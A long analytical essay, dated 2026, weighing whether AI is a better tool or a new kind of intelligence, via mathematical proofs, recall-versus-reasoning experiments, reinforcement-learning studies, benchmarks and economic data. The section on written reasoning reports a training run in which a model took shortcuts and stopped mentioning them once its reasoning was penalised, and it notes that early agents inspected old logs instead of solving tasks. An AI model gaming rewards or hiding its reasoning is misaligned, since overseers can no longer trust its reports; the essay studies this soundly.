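In May, Gowers suggested that AI might simply have a large advantage on certain problems, rather than being about to overtake mathematicians. A model knows a vast amount and can spend time on unlikely ideas, so it would do well wherever the hint complexity wasn't too high. But he doubted that AI's advantage would still be limited to such problems in two years. He thought the limit could last only if AI explored possible hints much less efficiently than people do, and he saw no obvious sign of that in the model's reasoning.

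So he predicted, against his own interpretation, that progress was not about to plateau and that AI would soon solve many problems that people couldn't explain away as easier than they had looked. He assumed that the cost of a given level of ability would keep falling.

He was right about the plateau. But the November proofs of the Riemann hypothesis and of VP ≠ VNP don't necessarily refute the idea that AI succeeds where a few hints are enough, because even a major theorem may take only a few hints to prove.

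Hint complexity depends on the ideas an expert would lack, so the length of the Riemann proof doesn't settle the question either. For example, "Check all the cases by computer" is a short hint that can lead to an enormous proof.

Alpöge's account of the ideas, in a letter that Mowshowitz reprints in part, is more useful. The proof adapts Stepanov's method, which relies on multiplicity, roughly the number of times something vanishes at a point. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent. Claude suggested imitating multiplicity with a chain of operations called theta lifts, and making the chain √X long for a sum over primes up to X. For primes up to a million, the chain has 1,000 links. Alpöge thinks this would make mathematicians "fall out of their chairs", but adds that in hindsight it could hardly have been anything else.

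He says there were tens of such moments. If there were 20, each worth five bits, the total would be 100 bits, and a system that could check only complete proofs would need about 10³⁰ attempts. If it could judge each idea separately, 640 would be enough. On these invented numbers, Claude must have either guessed far better than chance or recognised good ideas before the proof was complete. Both abilities are a large part of what people mean by a mathematician's insight.

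But the 100 bits depend on how surprised Alpöge was, and he admits that he has little expertise in parts of the proof. An expert might have found the same suggestions natural. Alpöge also supplied the analogy with a simpler setting, and his timeline starts on 6 October with an argument that OpenAI had just released. A measure of Claude's contribution would have to exclude both hints.

Another, less demanding explanation is that the proof makes one unexpected connection and then follows a very long but fairly routine argument, which would fit Gowers's first interpretation. According to Williams, Terence Tao said in March that the hypothesis would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between two existing areas. Williams thinks the proof is still too long and rough for anyone to say whether it contains ideas that will be useful elsewhere.

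In August, Gowers said he would be convinced that models could recognize promising approaches if one produced a proof that surprised him as much as the 2016 solution of the cap-set problem, which concerns how large a set can be without containing certain simple patterns. That solution gave a far better bound than earlier work, used a method unlike anything he had thought of trying, and led to a flurry of further research. The Riemann proof surpasses all earlier results on its problem, but its method builds on a known one, and further research has barely begun.

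Even if AI turns out to be limited to proofs that need only short sequences of hints, this would be weak evidence that it is only a better tool, because, as Gowers points out, proofs that need long sequences are very difficult for people to find too.

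## Experiments on whether models recall, recombine or reason

A model that gives a correct proof may have recalled it from its training data, combined ideas that were already known, or found a step that nobody had published. In January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro produced proofs of several Erdős problems. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that some of these problems already had solutions in the literature. Problem 397 had appeared in China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad, so a model could have recalled the answer. Problem 728 was open, but known methods were enough to solve it.

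No model could have recalled a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, because nobody had proved it before Alpöge and Claude did in November 2026. The dispute over the famous results is about whether the model combined known pieces or did something more. Recall is a bigger worry for tests whose answers are already public, which provide much of the evidence that models are good at mathematics in general.

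### Altered problems

The simplest way to detect recall is to change a problem so that the remembered answer becomes wrong. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) describes a strict version of this test, in which the experimenters change exactly one number in each school problem that a model can answer without writing out any reasoning. A model that remembers the problem may repeat the old answer, whereas one that works it out should give a new one.

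*Fragile Reasoning* (2026) uses 677 pairs of problems. The two problems in each pair have the same answer and differ only in the characters' names (341 pairs) or in the format of the numbers, such as "5 dollars" for "$5" (336 pairs). A model that solves the original but not the altered version was probably relying on the wording.

A model can pass both tests if it has memorised a method rather than an answer. The harder alterations in *MATH-Perturb* (2025) therefore change the problem so that the method no longer works. For example, they remove a symmetry that made the problem easy, or make a number too large for brute force, just as listing every seating plan works for five guests but not for 500.

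Studies of this kind go back several years. *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks* (2026) reviews some of them, including one in which models often made arithmetic errors or took invalid steps when given new numbers. Most of the models in those early studies are now obsolete, so their failures are mainly of historical interest.

*The Riddle Riddle* (2026) tested nine more recent models on riddles and on altered versions without the trick. In one familiar riddle, a boy's father dies in a crash and the surgeon says, "I can't operate, he's my son." The surgeon is the boy's mother. An altered version might say that the surgeon is the boy's father, so the literal answer is correct. The models looked for a trick in 82.7% of the genuine riddles and 49.7% of the altered ones. Greater memorisation of a riddle was associated with higher odds of a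 correct answer on the original (multiplied by 1.43) and lower odds on the altered version (multiplied by 0.76). Gemini 3.1 Pro usually avoided the mistake, but each of the other eight models looked for a trick in more than a third of the altered riddles.

This is good evidence that memory can override the text a model is given, but it doesn't show that the model is unable to reason. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) found that the first word of a response can determine which strategy a model uses. Making a model begin with a word such as "Okay", which tends to lead to more checking and backtracking, improved performance by up to 60% on arithmetic problems with altered rules, so the model had an ability that it didn't use by default.

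When a model correctly answers an altered problem, it is unlikely to have memorised the answer. The result is weaker evidence about whether the model combined familiar methods or found a new one.

### Does training add solutions or make them more likely?

Reinforcement learning rewards a model's successful attempts, so it may only reinforce solutions the model could already produce. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by comparing models before reinforcement learning (called base models) with the same models after it. They gave each version many attempts at every problem, sometimes more than 1,000, and counted the problem as solved if any attempt succeeded.

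The trained versions did better on the first attempt, but the base models overtook them on every mathematics benchmark when given tens or hundreds of attempts. With 128 attempts at each problem in one set, a base model with 32 billion adjustable values solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version did. In another experiment, training raised single-attempt success on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5% but reduced the share that the model could solve within 256 attempts.

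With so many attempts, a model could guess some answers correctly. Yue and colleagues therefore read the written reasoning for the hardest school problems that the models had solved. The base model and the trained version had each answered 25 of these. The base model gave at least one valid argument for 24 of its 25, and the trained version did so for 23. The base model also assigned a high probability to the trained model's solutions, which suggests that it could have written them. Yue and colleagues conclude that training made solutions the base model could already produce more likely and added no fundamentally new ones.

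Even if they are right, the base model didn't necessarily memorise the solutions. It may have recalled them, combined known methods or reasoned its way to them. The experiment shows which stage of training an ability comes from, but reveals little about what kind of ability it is.

A model can also lose solutions during training. It usually makes only a few attempts at each problem, so a solution it finds once in 200 attempts will rarely appear among them. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) found in a study with 3,000 prompts that the losses concentrate on problems that the model rarely solves.

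Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that a model's score over 256 attempts can fall even if it is learning to solve some new problems. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem and one succeeds. If its true success rate is one in eight, the chance that it would fail 256 times in a row is about one in 700 trillion. More practice on that problem can hardly improve the 256-attempt score, but it does make the model's solutions less varied, which can make it fail other problems.

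Chen and colleagues found that some problems the base model had failed 256 times became solvable early in training, but a larger number went from solvable to unsolved. They then designed a training method that concentrates on problems the model hasn't yet solved. The table gives the percentage of problems solved within 256 attempts.

| Test | Base model | Standard training | Focus on unsolved problems |
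|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 96.2 | 92.0 | 96.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 78.5 | 68.7 | 78.5 |
| MinervaMath | 80.9 | 72.4 | 81.1 |
| AIME 2025 | 53.3 | 50.0 | 63.3 |

The new method prevented the losses, but it clearly beat the base model on only one test, AIME 2025, where the margin amounted to three of the 30 problems.

*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) provides much stronger evidence that training can add something. Its puzzles are based on a 2010 computer game in which the player builds a factory that sorts robots by the coloured tapes they carry. The model is unlikely to have seen any solutions, because the original ones existed only as images on old websites, and Sun and colleagues invented new puzzles and a new notation for the answers. On one family of puzzles, a model with four billion adjustable values failed all 128 attempts at each of 100 test problems.

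The model learned nothing when it was rewarded only for complete solutions, because it never produced one. Sun and colleagues therefore first gave partial credit for each check an answer passed, and later switched to rewarding complete solutions. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 training steps, then rose suddenly, and the trained model solved the whole family of problems.

The base model failed 12,800 times in a row, so it probably could not already solve these puzzles. But the partial credit came from people and worked like a series of hints. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also reports gains at 256 attempts, with targeted guidance from a teacher. Yue and colleagues found that a model can learn new patterns by imitating a stronger one. In both cases, the student may have learned solutions that the teacher could already produce.

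Sun and colleagues also tested trained models on three types of creativity described by the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden, using programs that simulate a bouncing ball. The models did fairly well on harder versions of familiar tasks and on tasks that combined skills they had learned separately. They did worst when a task needed a different kind of solution, such as noticing that a special starting position makes the ball repeat the same path forever. These were small models from 2025, but the results are what we would expect if models recombine well and rarely find a new step.

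The distinction between adding solutions and making them more likely may also be less sharp than it sounds. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that small improvements at each step multiply over a long proof. Suppose a proof needs 20 steps and a model gets each one right half the time. It will complete about one proof in a million. If training raises its success at each step to 90%, without teaching it any new steps, it will complete about one in eight.

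All these experiments used small models that anyone can download. Companies don't release the base versions of their leading models, so outsiders can't repeat the comparison on the systems that proved theorems in 2026.

### Models that know nothing after a chosen date

Another way to rule out recall is to train a model only on text from before a discovery. Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, has suggested training a system on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it can derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. According to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*, he would count success as artificial general intelligence. In *The Einstein Test*, Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues (2026) propose a similar test of whether a model can independently rediscover known breakthroughs.

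Researchers have built models with historical cut-off dates. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) lists several, including Talkie-1930, which has 13 billion adjustable values, and GPT-1900, which has about three billion. A third, TypewriterLM, learned from 54 billion tokens of pre-1913 English (*Wieszcz-XIX*, 2026), while leading models learn from trillions. If one of these models failed to derive general relativity, its small size and the shortage of text would be obvious explanations, so we could conclude little about language models in general.

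Success would be impressive only if no text from after the cut-off had slipped in, for example through a later edition or a misdated scan, and this is difficult to check. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) describes a model of classical Chinese and a test of its 1840 cut-off. The test uses year-by-year histories compiled after 1840 and measures how poorly the model predicts the account of each year. Predictions worsened gradually rather than suddenly at 1840, and the decline began earlier because the court chronicles that dominate this part of the training text stop in 1820. Predictions also worsened for other models trained on old text, whether or not that text ended in 1840, so the decline doesn't confirm the cut-off date.

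Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA, 2026) avoids the problem by using simulated worlds whose hidden rules agents have to work out from evidence. Information still leaked in early runs, when agents that could see old logs or shared folders sometimes tried to inspect previous attempts instead of rediscovering the rules. ARIA runs one of its two benchmarks 50 times per model so that the failures are visible too.

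A historical test also gives the model the benefit of hindsight. Choosing the right question was part of Einstein's achievement, and anyone who asks a model with a 1911 knowledge cutoff for a new theory of gravity has already made that choice for it. The organisers of First Proof also know that their problems can be solved, but the solutions are too recent to be in the training data. The project can therefore test leading models without training a new one.

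*LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) also uses general relativity as an example. Zahavy, who works at Google DeepMind, accepts that AI has mastered finding statistical patterns and is quickly mastering formal proof. He argues that it lacks a mechanism for inventing new explanations when data are scarce, as Einstein did. The proofs of 2026 don't directly refute this, because Zahavy had already accepted AI's progress in formal proof. But proof and hypothesis can't always be separated as he suggests. OpenAI's model had to explore the possibility that the unit distance conjecture, which most experts believed, was false, and this is at least a modest example of a hypothesis with little evidence behind it.

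### Looking inside a model

Researchers can also examine a model's internal computations. In 2025, a team at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One set of signals estimated the total, while another used the memorised fact that 6 + 9 ends in 5. Even for this simple sum, the model combined recalled pieces to get 95 rather than retrieving a single stored fact.

In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) examined what changes inside a model during training on mathematics. They used a sparse autoencoder, a program that separates a model's internal numbers into signals that are easier to interpret. Most of the signals that grew stronger concerned layout, such as the breaks between steps and the symbols around a formula.

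Du and colleagues then added these signals to the untrained model. When marking required a correct answer in the correct format, its score rose from 5.0% to 19.2%, slightly above the trained model's 17.5%. The score changed much less when marking ignored the format. So most of the early improvement came from putting answers in a form the marking program could read. Du and colleagues also collected 29 problems that a related model solved only after training. The untrained version solved each within 64 attempts, which agrees with Yue and colleagues' findings.

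Longer training helped more, with accuracy measured regardless of format rising from 30.0% to 40.8% after another 2,000 steps. This seems to be a real but modest gain in mathematics, in models with only 1.5 billion parameters.

Interventions like these are better evidence than observing that a signal appears at the right moment. The internal evidence from the enzyme search is limited largely because it relies on such observations. Du and colleagues found, for example, that removing a small group of arithmetic signals greatly reduced the model's accuracy, while removing a comparable group of layout signals or random signals had almost no effect. The arithmetic signals must therefore contribute to the answers.

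*Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) renames the actions in a block-stacking puzzle and examines what happens inside models as they solve it. Even moderately sized models can solve 60% to 70% of the standard problems, because the usual names of the actions are common in the training data and have helpful associations. Reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer, still do well when misleading names replace the familiar ones. The paper argues that these models build a new internal picture of the puzzle as they work. If so, they are doing more than recalling associations, although building a picture of an unfamiliar problem is a smaller achievement than finding a new idea.

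Researchers have so far used these methods to explain how models solve short calculations and puzzles. A research proof can take millions of words of reasoning, and the crucial choice could be anywhere in them.

### Why written reasoning is weak evidence

Reading what the model wrote while it worked would be much easier, but the text may be a poor guide to what the model did. Shankar read it for the unit distance problem and was impressed by the model's originality. However, when Anthropic's researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described the school method of carrying the one, which didn't match the computation they had traced.

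Training can make a model's written reasoning less reliable. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that was not part of any production model. In that run, a penalty for taking shortcuts (earning the reward without doing the task properly) accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%, while words about shortcuts in the reasoning fell by 61%. The share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run in which the reasoning was hidden from the grader, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at roughly the same rate, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions.

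This is a warning about Gowers's proposal to penalise models for exploring too many dead ends. If developers applied that penalty to the written reasoning, the model might explore fewer dead ends, or it might just stop describing them as dead ends. Either way, its judgement would look better to someone reading the text.

A correct answer also does not guarantee that the reasoning given for it is sound. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) cites earlier work in which models often reached correct answers through incorrect reasoning.

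The written reasoning does carry some information, though. *Many Solutions, One Answer* (2026) describes an experiment on puzzles with several valid solutions. The experimenters cut off a model's reasoning at nine points, from 10% to 90% of the way through, and had the model continue 16 times from each cut. The model committed to a solution gradually over much of the reasoning, with a jump when it first tried out a value. If it had settled on a solution at the start, nearly all the continuations would have reached that solution. Reasoning also tended to be longer on puzzles where the model's usual procedure would run into more dead ends. The experimenters caution that these results describe the written reasoning and don't establish how the models compute their answers.

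The record for the unit distance proof is therefore better evidence of the order in which the model wrote down its ideas than of where the crucial idea came from.

### Do people do anything other than recombine?

Recombining existing knowledge doesn't distinguish AI models from mathematicians. People who consider AI a better tool sometimes say that it only recombines what people already know, and this is probably true of many AI results. But Guth and Katz's proof, which Gowers uses as an example of a surprising argument, also built on other people's methods. At the finest level of detail, every formal proof, whether by a person or a model, is just a combination of known rules.

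Even Einstein built on earlier work. By 1911, special relativity was six years old and the mathematics of curved space was much older. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* explains that before special relativity, Hendrik Lorentz had proposed that objects shorten as they move through the ether, the invisible medium that was supposed to carry light. Einstein's theory kept the shortening but didn't need the ether. His main innovation was to give up an assumption that other physicists had kept, and "recombination" describes that poorly.

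It is therefore more useful to ask how far apart the pieces were and how unlikely anyone was to combine them, which hint complexity is meant to measure. Joining two neighbouring results is routine, but a model that connects a geometry problem with towers of number fields, when experts on both had missed the connection, has done something mathematicians would call creative in a colleague.

Models and people may still differ in how often they abandon an assumption or invent a concept that others go on to use. The failures Sun and colleagues found on unconventional solutions suggest such a difference. But their experiment compared models with one another, and most people would presumably fail those tasks too. To show that people have an ability that models lack, someone would have to give the same unfamiliar problems to current models and good mathematicians, with the same information and enough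 time.

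## Whether ability in mathematics carries over to other work

AI's mathematical proofs are little help in forecasting its effects on hospitals or law firms unless the ability behind them carries over to other tasks. Researchers call this transfer, meaning good performance on kinds of tasks unlike those a system was trained on. If AI is a better tool, its performance should fall as the work becomes less like its training problems, whereas if it is a new kind of intelligence, it should keep most of its ability.

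### Breadth within science

Two families of models have produced results in fields that few people could master together. OpenAI's models settled problems about geometry and fluids, and OpenAI also announced advances in cryptography and complexity theory. OpenAI's GPT-5 made protein production cheaper in Ginkgo's laboratory. Anthropic's Claude did much of the work on the Riemann hypothesis and found the ART enzymes.

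So these successes didn't each require a specialized system like AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes. But that doesn't show that ability in one field improves ability in another. Developers train the models on text from every field, so Claude may have learned number theory and biology separately, as a person might learn French and tennis. To test whether learning mathematics helps with biology, someone would have to train two copies of a model, leave the mathematics problems out of one copy's training, and compare the two on biology. Only the companies that build the leading models could run this test on them.

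The models also needed very different amounts of scaffolding, the software and instructions that people add to a model. The unit distance disproof needed no special search program, whereas Claude relied on a long prompt and specialist design programs in the protein experiment. OpenAI admitted that GPT-5's scientific work could be sensitive to scaffolding and warm-up problems, and that the company had hand-picked its examples.

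Scaffolding seems to matter less than it did, at least in mathematics, where general-purpose models with a few simple tools beat an earlier, more elaborate system on the integer-sequence conjectures. It still seems to help with harder problems, since ProofCouncil did better than GPT-6 Astra alone on First Proof's October batch. Special training is harder for outsiders to detect, because a model that its developer describes as general-purpose may have been trained on thousands of problems in number theory or protein design, and its results would look the same with or without that training.

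### Are models that are good at one thing good at others?

Another approach is to compare many models on many tests. In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman proposed that a single general ability, g, lay behind people's results on different mental tests. The statistical method that grew out of his work, factor analysis, treats each score as a mixture:

$$\text{score}_{ij} = \lambda_j\, g_i + e_{ij}$$

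gᵢ is the general ability of model i, λⱼ is the loading, or how strongly test j depends on that ability, and eᵢⱼ is everything else that affects the score. If we rescale the scores so that every test has the same spread, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. Tests with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8, for example, have a correlation of 0.72. The square of a loading is the share of the variation in models' scores on that test that general ability accounts for, which is 81% for the first test and 64% for the second. Researchers know only the scores, so they look for the loadings that best reproduce the correlations between tests.

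Studies have repeatedly found a large general factor in language models' test scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks. One factor accounted for 75% of the variation, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on it. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reviews earlier studies, in which the average correlation between two tests was 0.56 or 0.73, depending on the study. In one of these studies, a general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variation.

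*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) also found only positive correlations, but one was almost zero. Scores on HumanEval, a test of writing short programs, had a correlation of 0.04 with scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of hard general knowledge. This may be only weak evidence against a single general ability, because the study included pairs of tests even when only five models had taken both, and five models are too few to estimate a correlation reliably.

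A large general factor sounds like strong support for the intelligence reading, yet it can appear where no ability is shared. Imagine a company with two teams that never talk to each other. One improves its models' mathematics and the other improves their translation. Both teams get more computing every year, so both make progress. The company releases four models a year, with these invented scores out of 100 (mathematics first, then translation):

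| Year | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20, 20 | 20, 30 | 30, 20 | 30, 30 |
| 2 | 45, 45 | 45, 55 | 55, 45 | 55, 55 |
| 3 | 70, 70 | 70, 80 | 80, 70 | 80, 80 |

Among models from the same year, mathematics scores do not predict translation scores. Across all twelve models, however, the correlation between the two is 0.94, and a common form of factor analysis would attribute 97% of the variation to one factor. That factor is just the date, since newer models score higher on both, much as older schoolchildren have both bigger feet and larger vocabularies.

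Comparing only models of the same age and size would remove most of this effect, but a sample of 156 models is bound to mix ages and sizes. Defenders of the intelligence reading could reply that computing raises all the scores at once because it raises a general ability. That may be true, but the correlations would look much the same if it were false. The correlations can help forecast whether next year's models will be better at both tasks, but they can't show whether extra training in mathematics would improve a model's translation.

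The choice of tests also inflates the factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* itself concludes that many popular benchmarks measure the same thing. Runners' times over 800, 1,000 and 1,500 metres would also produce one strong factor, but it would not predict whether the runners can swim.

### Questions that people find easy

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) deliberately looked for weaknesses in AI models. They wrote questions that most people can answer and kept those that at least one of five models got wrong at least once in four tries. Failure on a question also had to look absurd. In one question, the model sees a picture of coffee mugs and has to count those in the foreground that have no steam. In another, it has to name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The 544 questions are grouped into families of four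 close variants.

The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86% when Kelly and colleagues required consistently correct answers across repeated tries and variants. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, names GPT-6.2 Astra as the best of the five, with 92.4%.

Random mistakes could explain most of the fall to 86%. If a model is right 97% of the time and its mistakes are random, it will get four answers in a row right only 89% of the time. Still, the lower figure matters more to anyone who wants to leave a model to work unsupervised. Because questions were included only if at least one model got them wrong, the exam can't show how often such failures occur in ordinary work.

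Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less there than on text. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 visual questions that people find easy, also found consistent weaknesses. The most extreme results come from *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), whose tasks include counting the separate regions in a picture. GPT-5.5 did best of the six models tested, with nine correct answers out of 85. Claude Fable 5 had three correct answers, while three people averaged 96%. These models are no longer the newest, but Claude Fable 5 already settled more than 40% of a sample of open integer-sequence conjectures.

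The models' errors may partly reflect poor vision, which would make even a brilliant mathematician miscount the mugs. Counting regions also requires looking again and keeping track of what you have already counted, so the errors may reflect a failure of intelligence too. The six models tended to succeed on different items, which suggests that some of their few successes were luck.

### Games without instructions

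Results are very different on *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the test closest to Chollet's idea of intelligence as efficient learning. It is a collection of turn-based games from the ARC Prize Foundation that come with no instructions. The player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan how to reach it. The games need no language or specialist knowledge, and people can solve all of them.

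When the foundation launched the test in March, every leading model scored below 1%, as The Decoder reported. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% a little later, according to the blog post *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*. GPT-6 Astra then reached 62.7% with the standard software, and 99.9% with software that preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores for different amounts of reasoning:

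| Reasoning effort | Model keeps only its own notes | Software also preserves its reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Once the model could remember its earlier reasoning, the amount of reasoning per move hardly mattered. Much of its trouble in the standard version therefore seems to come from losing track, rather than from being unable to work out the rules. The software arguably deserves as much credit as the model for the better score, but it gives much less help than a specialist program would, since human players also remember what they were thinking a move ago.

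Astra was also quick to learn. ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public, and Astra at its maximum setting used fewer actions than the median successful person on 96% of the levels. It invented a compact notation for each game's objects and rules and used it to plan. ARC Prize had expected that even after models began to solve the games, they would need far more exploration than people.

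This is the best evidence of transfer so far, with the large reservation that Astra may have practised on similar games. The games in the main test were not public, but ARC Prize had published 25 others, and a developer could produce thousands more in the same style. OpenAI had certainly paid attention to the test, because it published an account of two settings that raised GPT-5.6's score on it. If Astra did practise on similar games, the test gave it new rules for a familiar kind of task.

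ARC Prize defines a general intelligence as a system that can learn any skill a human can, just as efficiently, and it doesn't call Astra one. It points out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life.

### Long tasks and judgement

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, rates tasks by how long people need for them and looks for the length at which a model starts to fail. That length doubled about every seven months on METR's original chart, and more recently about every four months. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the results with longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that progress remained exponential on some tasks but that the models were weaker where the work needed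 judgement. When models designed new tests of AI, METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The tool reading predicts both failures, because no program can grade a research idea during training. A score of zero is hard to explain away, even though many of the tests that human researchers propose are presumably useless too. METR had seen a milder version of the problem before. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that agents do substantially worse when their work is scored as a whole rather than by an algorithm. Code that passes every automatic test can still be unacceptable to any colleague who reviews it.

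Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks that benchmarks exaggerate the length of real work that AI can do. For tasks at which models succeed 80% of the time, benchmark-based estimates of length are 33 times what OpenAI sees internally and 41 times what Google sees. His comparison is weakened by deriving these estimates from a broader index of ability instead of METR's own measurements of those models, but only a very large error would close a 33-fold gap.

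Models seem to do even worse at office work. The College Fix's *‘Far from human level’* (2026) reports on a study from the University of California, Berkeley, in which popular models scored below 25% on job tasks from more than 50 industries. That was in July, so the scores are probably out of date, but these models belong to the same families that were already solving open problems at the time. None of these tests covers physical work, which people still did in most of the biological studies.

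### Agents at work inside OpenAI

The most detailed figures from actual use appear in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). The company estimated how often its agents finished the tasks that its own researchers gave them, without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) sets out the results:

| Task | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
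| Would take a person four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

The agents' success also depended heavily on the type of task. Between August and mid-October, they succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users.

The improvement since March may not all be due to better agents. OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed which tasks they give them. If agents always succeeded at 80% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones, increasing the share of easy tasks from 5% to 43% would raise overall success from 23% to 46%. The success rate could also understate the improvement, since people who come to trust an agent tend to give it harder work. Repeating a fixed set of tasks every few months would show how much the agents themselves have improved.

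Even so, 46% is far from the near-perfect scores on ARC-AGI-3. Conditions here also favour AI, because the work is mostly programming, the developers use their own models, and the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices. If ability in mathematics carried over smoothly to other work, it should have done so here first.

### Why the economy hardly shows it yet

Outside the AI companies, the effects are small. *The AI Boom’s Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) estimates that building data centres has raised US output by about 0.3%, or 0.6% when combined with the stock market boom. These figures measure only the effect of spending money, though people sometimes quote them as a verdict on what AI can do. In Furman's simulation, a data centre left empty would have much the same effect. The simulation leaves out productivity gains, and he describes the signs of them as "debatable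 and not large".

Other economists mostly agree. In the Federal Reserve staff paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) found that AI had small effects on productivity and attributed the recent pickup in productivity to causes that predate generative AI. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* makes a similar case. Output per hour grew by about 2.5% in the year to early 2026. But total factor productivity, which measures how well the economy turns all its inputs into output, grew by only 0.07% after adjusting for how hard firms were using their workers and machines.

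Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, reports the optimistic view that firms are entering a "harvest phase". In this view, productivity follows a J-curve, dipping while firms spend time and money learning to use a new technology and rising later.

The small effects are easy to explain if AI is a better tool. Most jobs don't consist of well-posed problems with checkable answers, so a machine that excels at those problems changes little.

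But a general intelligence could produce the same statistics at this stage. Carollo and colleagues found that most firms use AI little or not at all, and AI can't raise a firm's output if the firm doesn't use it, however capable it is. Firms also have to reorganise to benefit. Rinehart (2026), in testimony to the US Senate, recalls that factories had arranged their machines around one large central engine. Electric motors made a better layout possible, but only for manufacturers willing to redesign the factory. Fortune (2026) notes that output per hour also grew faster than total factor productivity during the computer and internet boom of the 1990s. RAND explains that official output figures largely miss the benefits of free services such as chatbots.

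The timing matters too, because Carollo and colleagues did most of their analysis in June, before nearly all of the famous results. Furman told the Chinese business outlet Yicai in July that perhaps 10% of firms had worked out how to get marked gains from AI. If firms that produce a tenth of the economy's output became 20% more productive over four years, total productivity would rise by 2%, or half a percentage point a year. A gain of that size is hard to distinguish from normal variation in productivity growth.

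Looking inside the firms that use AI most would be more informative. The view that AI is a better tool will look much stronger if these firms' gains stay confined to programming and similar work after they have had time to reorganise, and doubtful if the gains spread to planning, negotiating and managing.

### What an uneven profile means

Uneven ability alone can't support the view that AI is a new kind of intelligence. A pocket calculator's abilities are extremely uneven, and nobody thinks it has a strange kind of mind. Unevenness doesn't support the view that AI is a better tool either, because "easy" in these tests means easy for people, whose eyes and brains evolved to make sense of scenes at a glance. People would look badly uneven too if we measured them by what is easy for a computer, such as multiplying 20-digit numbers.

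If models are strong wherever a program can mark their practice attempts and weak elsewhere, their abilities simply reflect how they were trained. Much of the evidence fits this pattern. Models excel at proofs and programming contests, and METR found them weak at designing tests and scoring philosophical arguments.

Checkability explains a good part of the profile, but other things must matter as well, such as how a model takes in images and how much it has to remember. The models make most of their mistakes in vision, even though a program can easily mark an answer such as a count of coffee mugs. OpenAI's agents did badly at a kind of programming, where it is usually possible to run the code and see whether it works, but did well at watching for trouble in training runs, which sounds more like judgement. Claude also had no checker to confirm that the ART repeats were interesting.

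Some of these weaknesses also matter more than others. A specialist program might fix poor vision. Poor judgement about which research is worth doing bears much more directly on the disagreement between the two readings, so METR's result is stronger evidence against the intelligence reading than the errors in counting mugs.

Current weaknesses are a poor guide to what models will be able to do later, because scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from below 1% to nearly perfect within the year. If weaknesses disappear only after someone publishes them and developers train on them, developers are fixing the models one weakness at a time, which fits the view that AI is a better tool. If unpublished weaknesses shrink just as fast, something more general is improving.

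Kelly and colleagues have released about a fifth of their questions, so it will be possible to see whether later models improve equally on the released and hidden questions. But the two sets test many of the same skills, so practice on the released questions would also help with the hidden ones. A fairer test would keep whole skills secret for a year or two, then try them on models whose developers had never heard of them.

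## Whether proving theorems is the right test of intelligence

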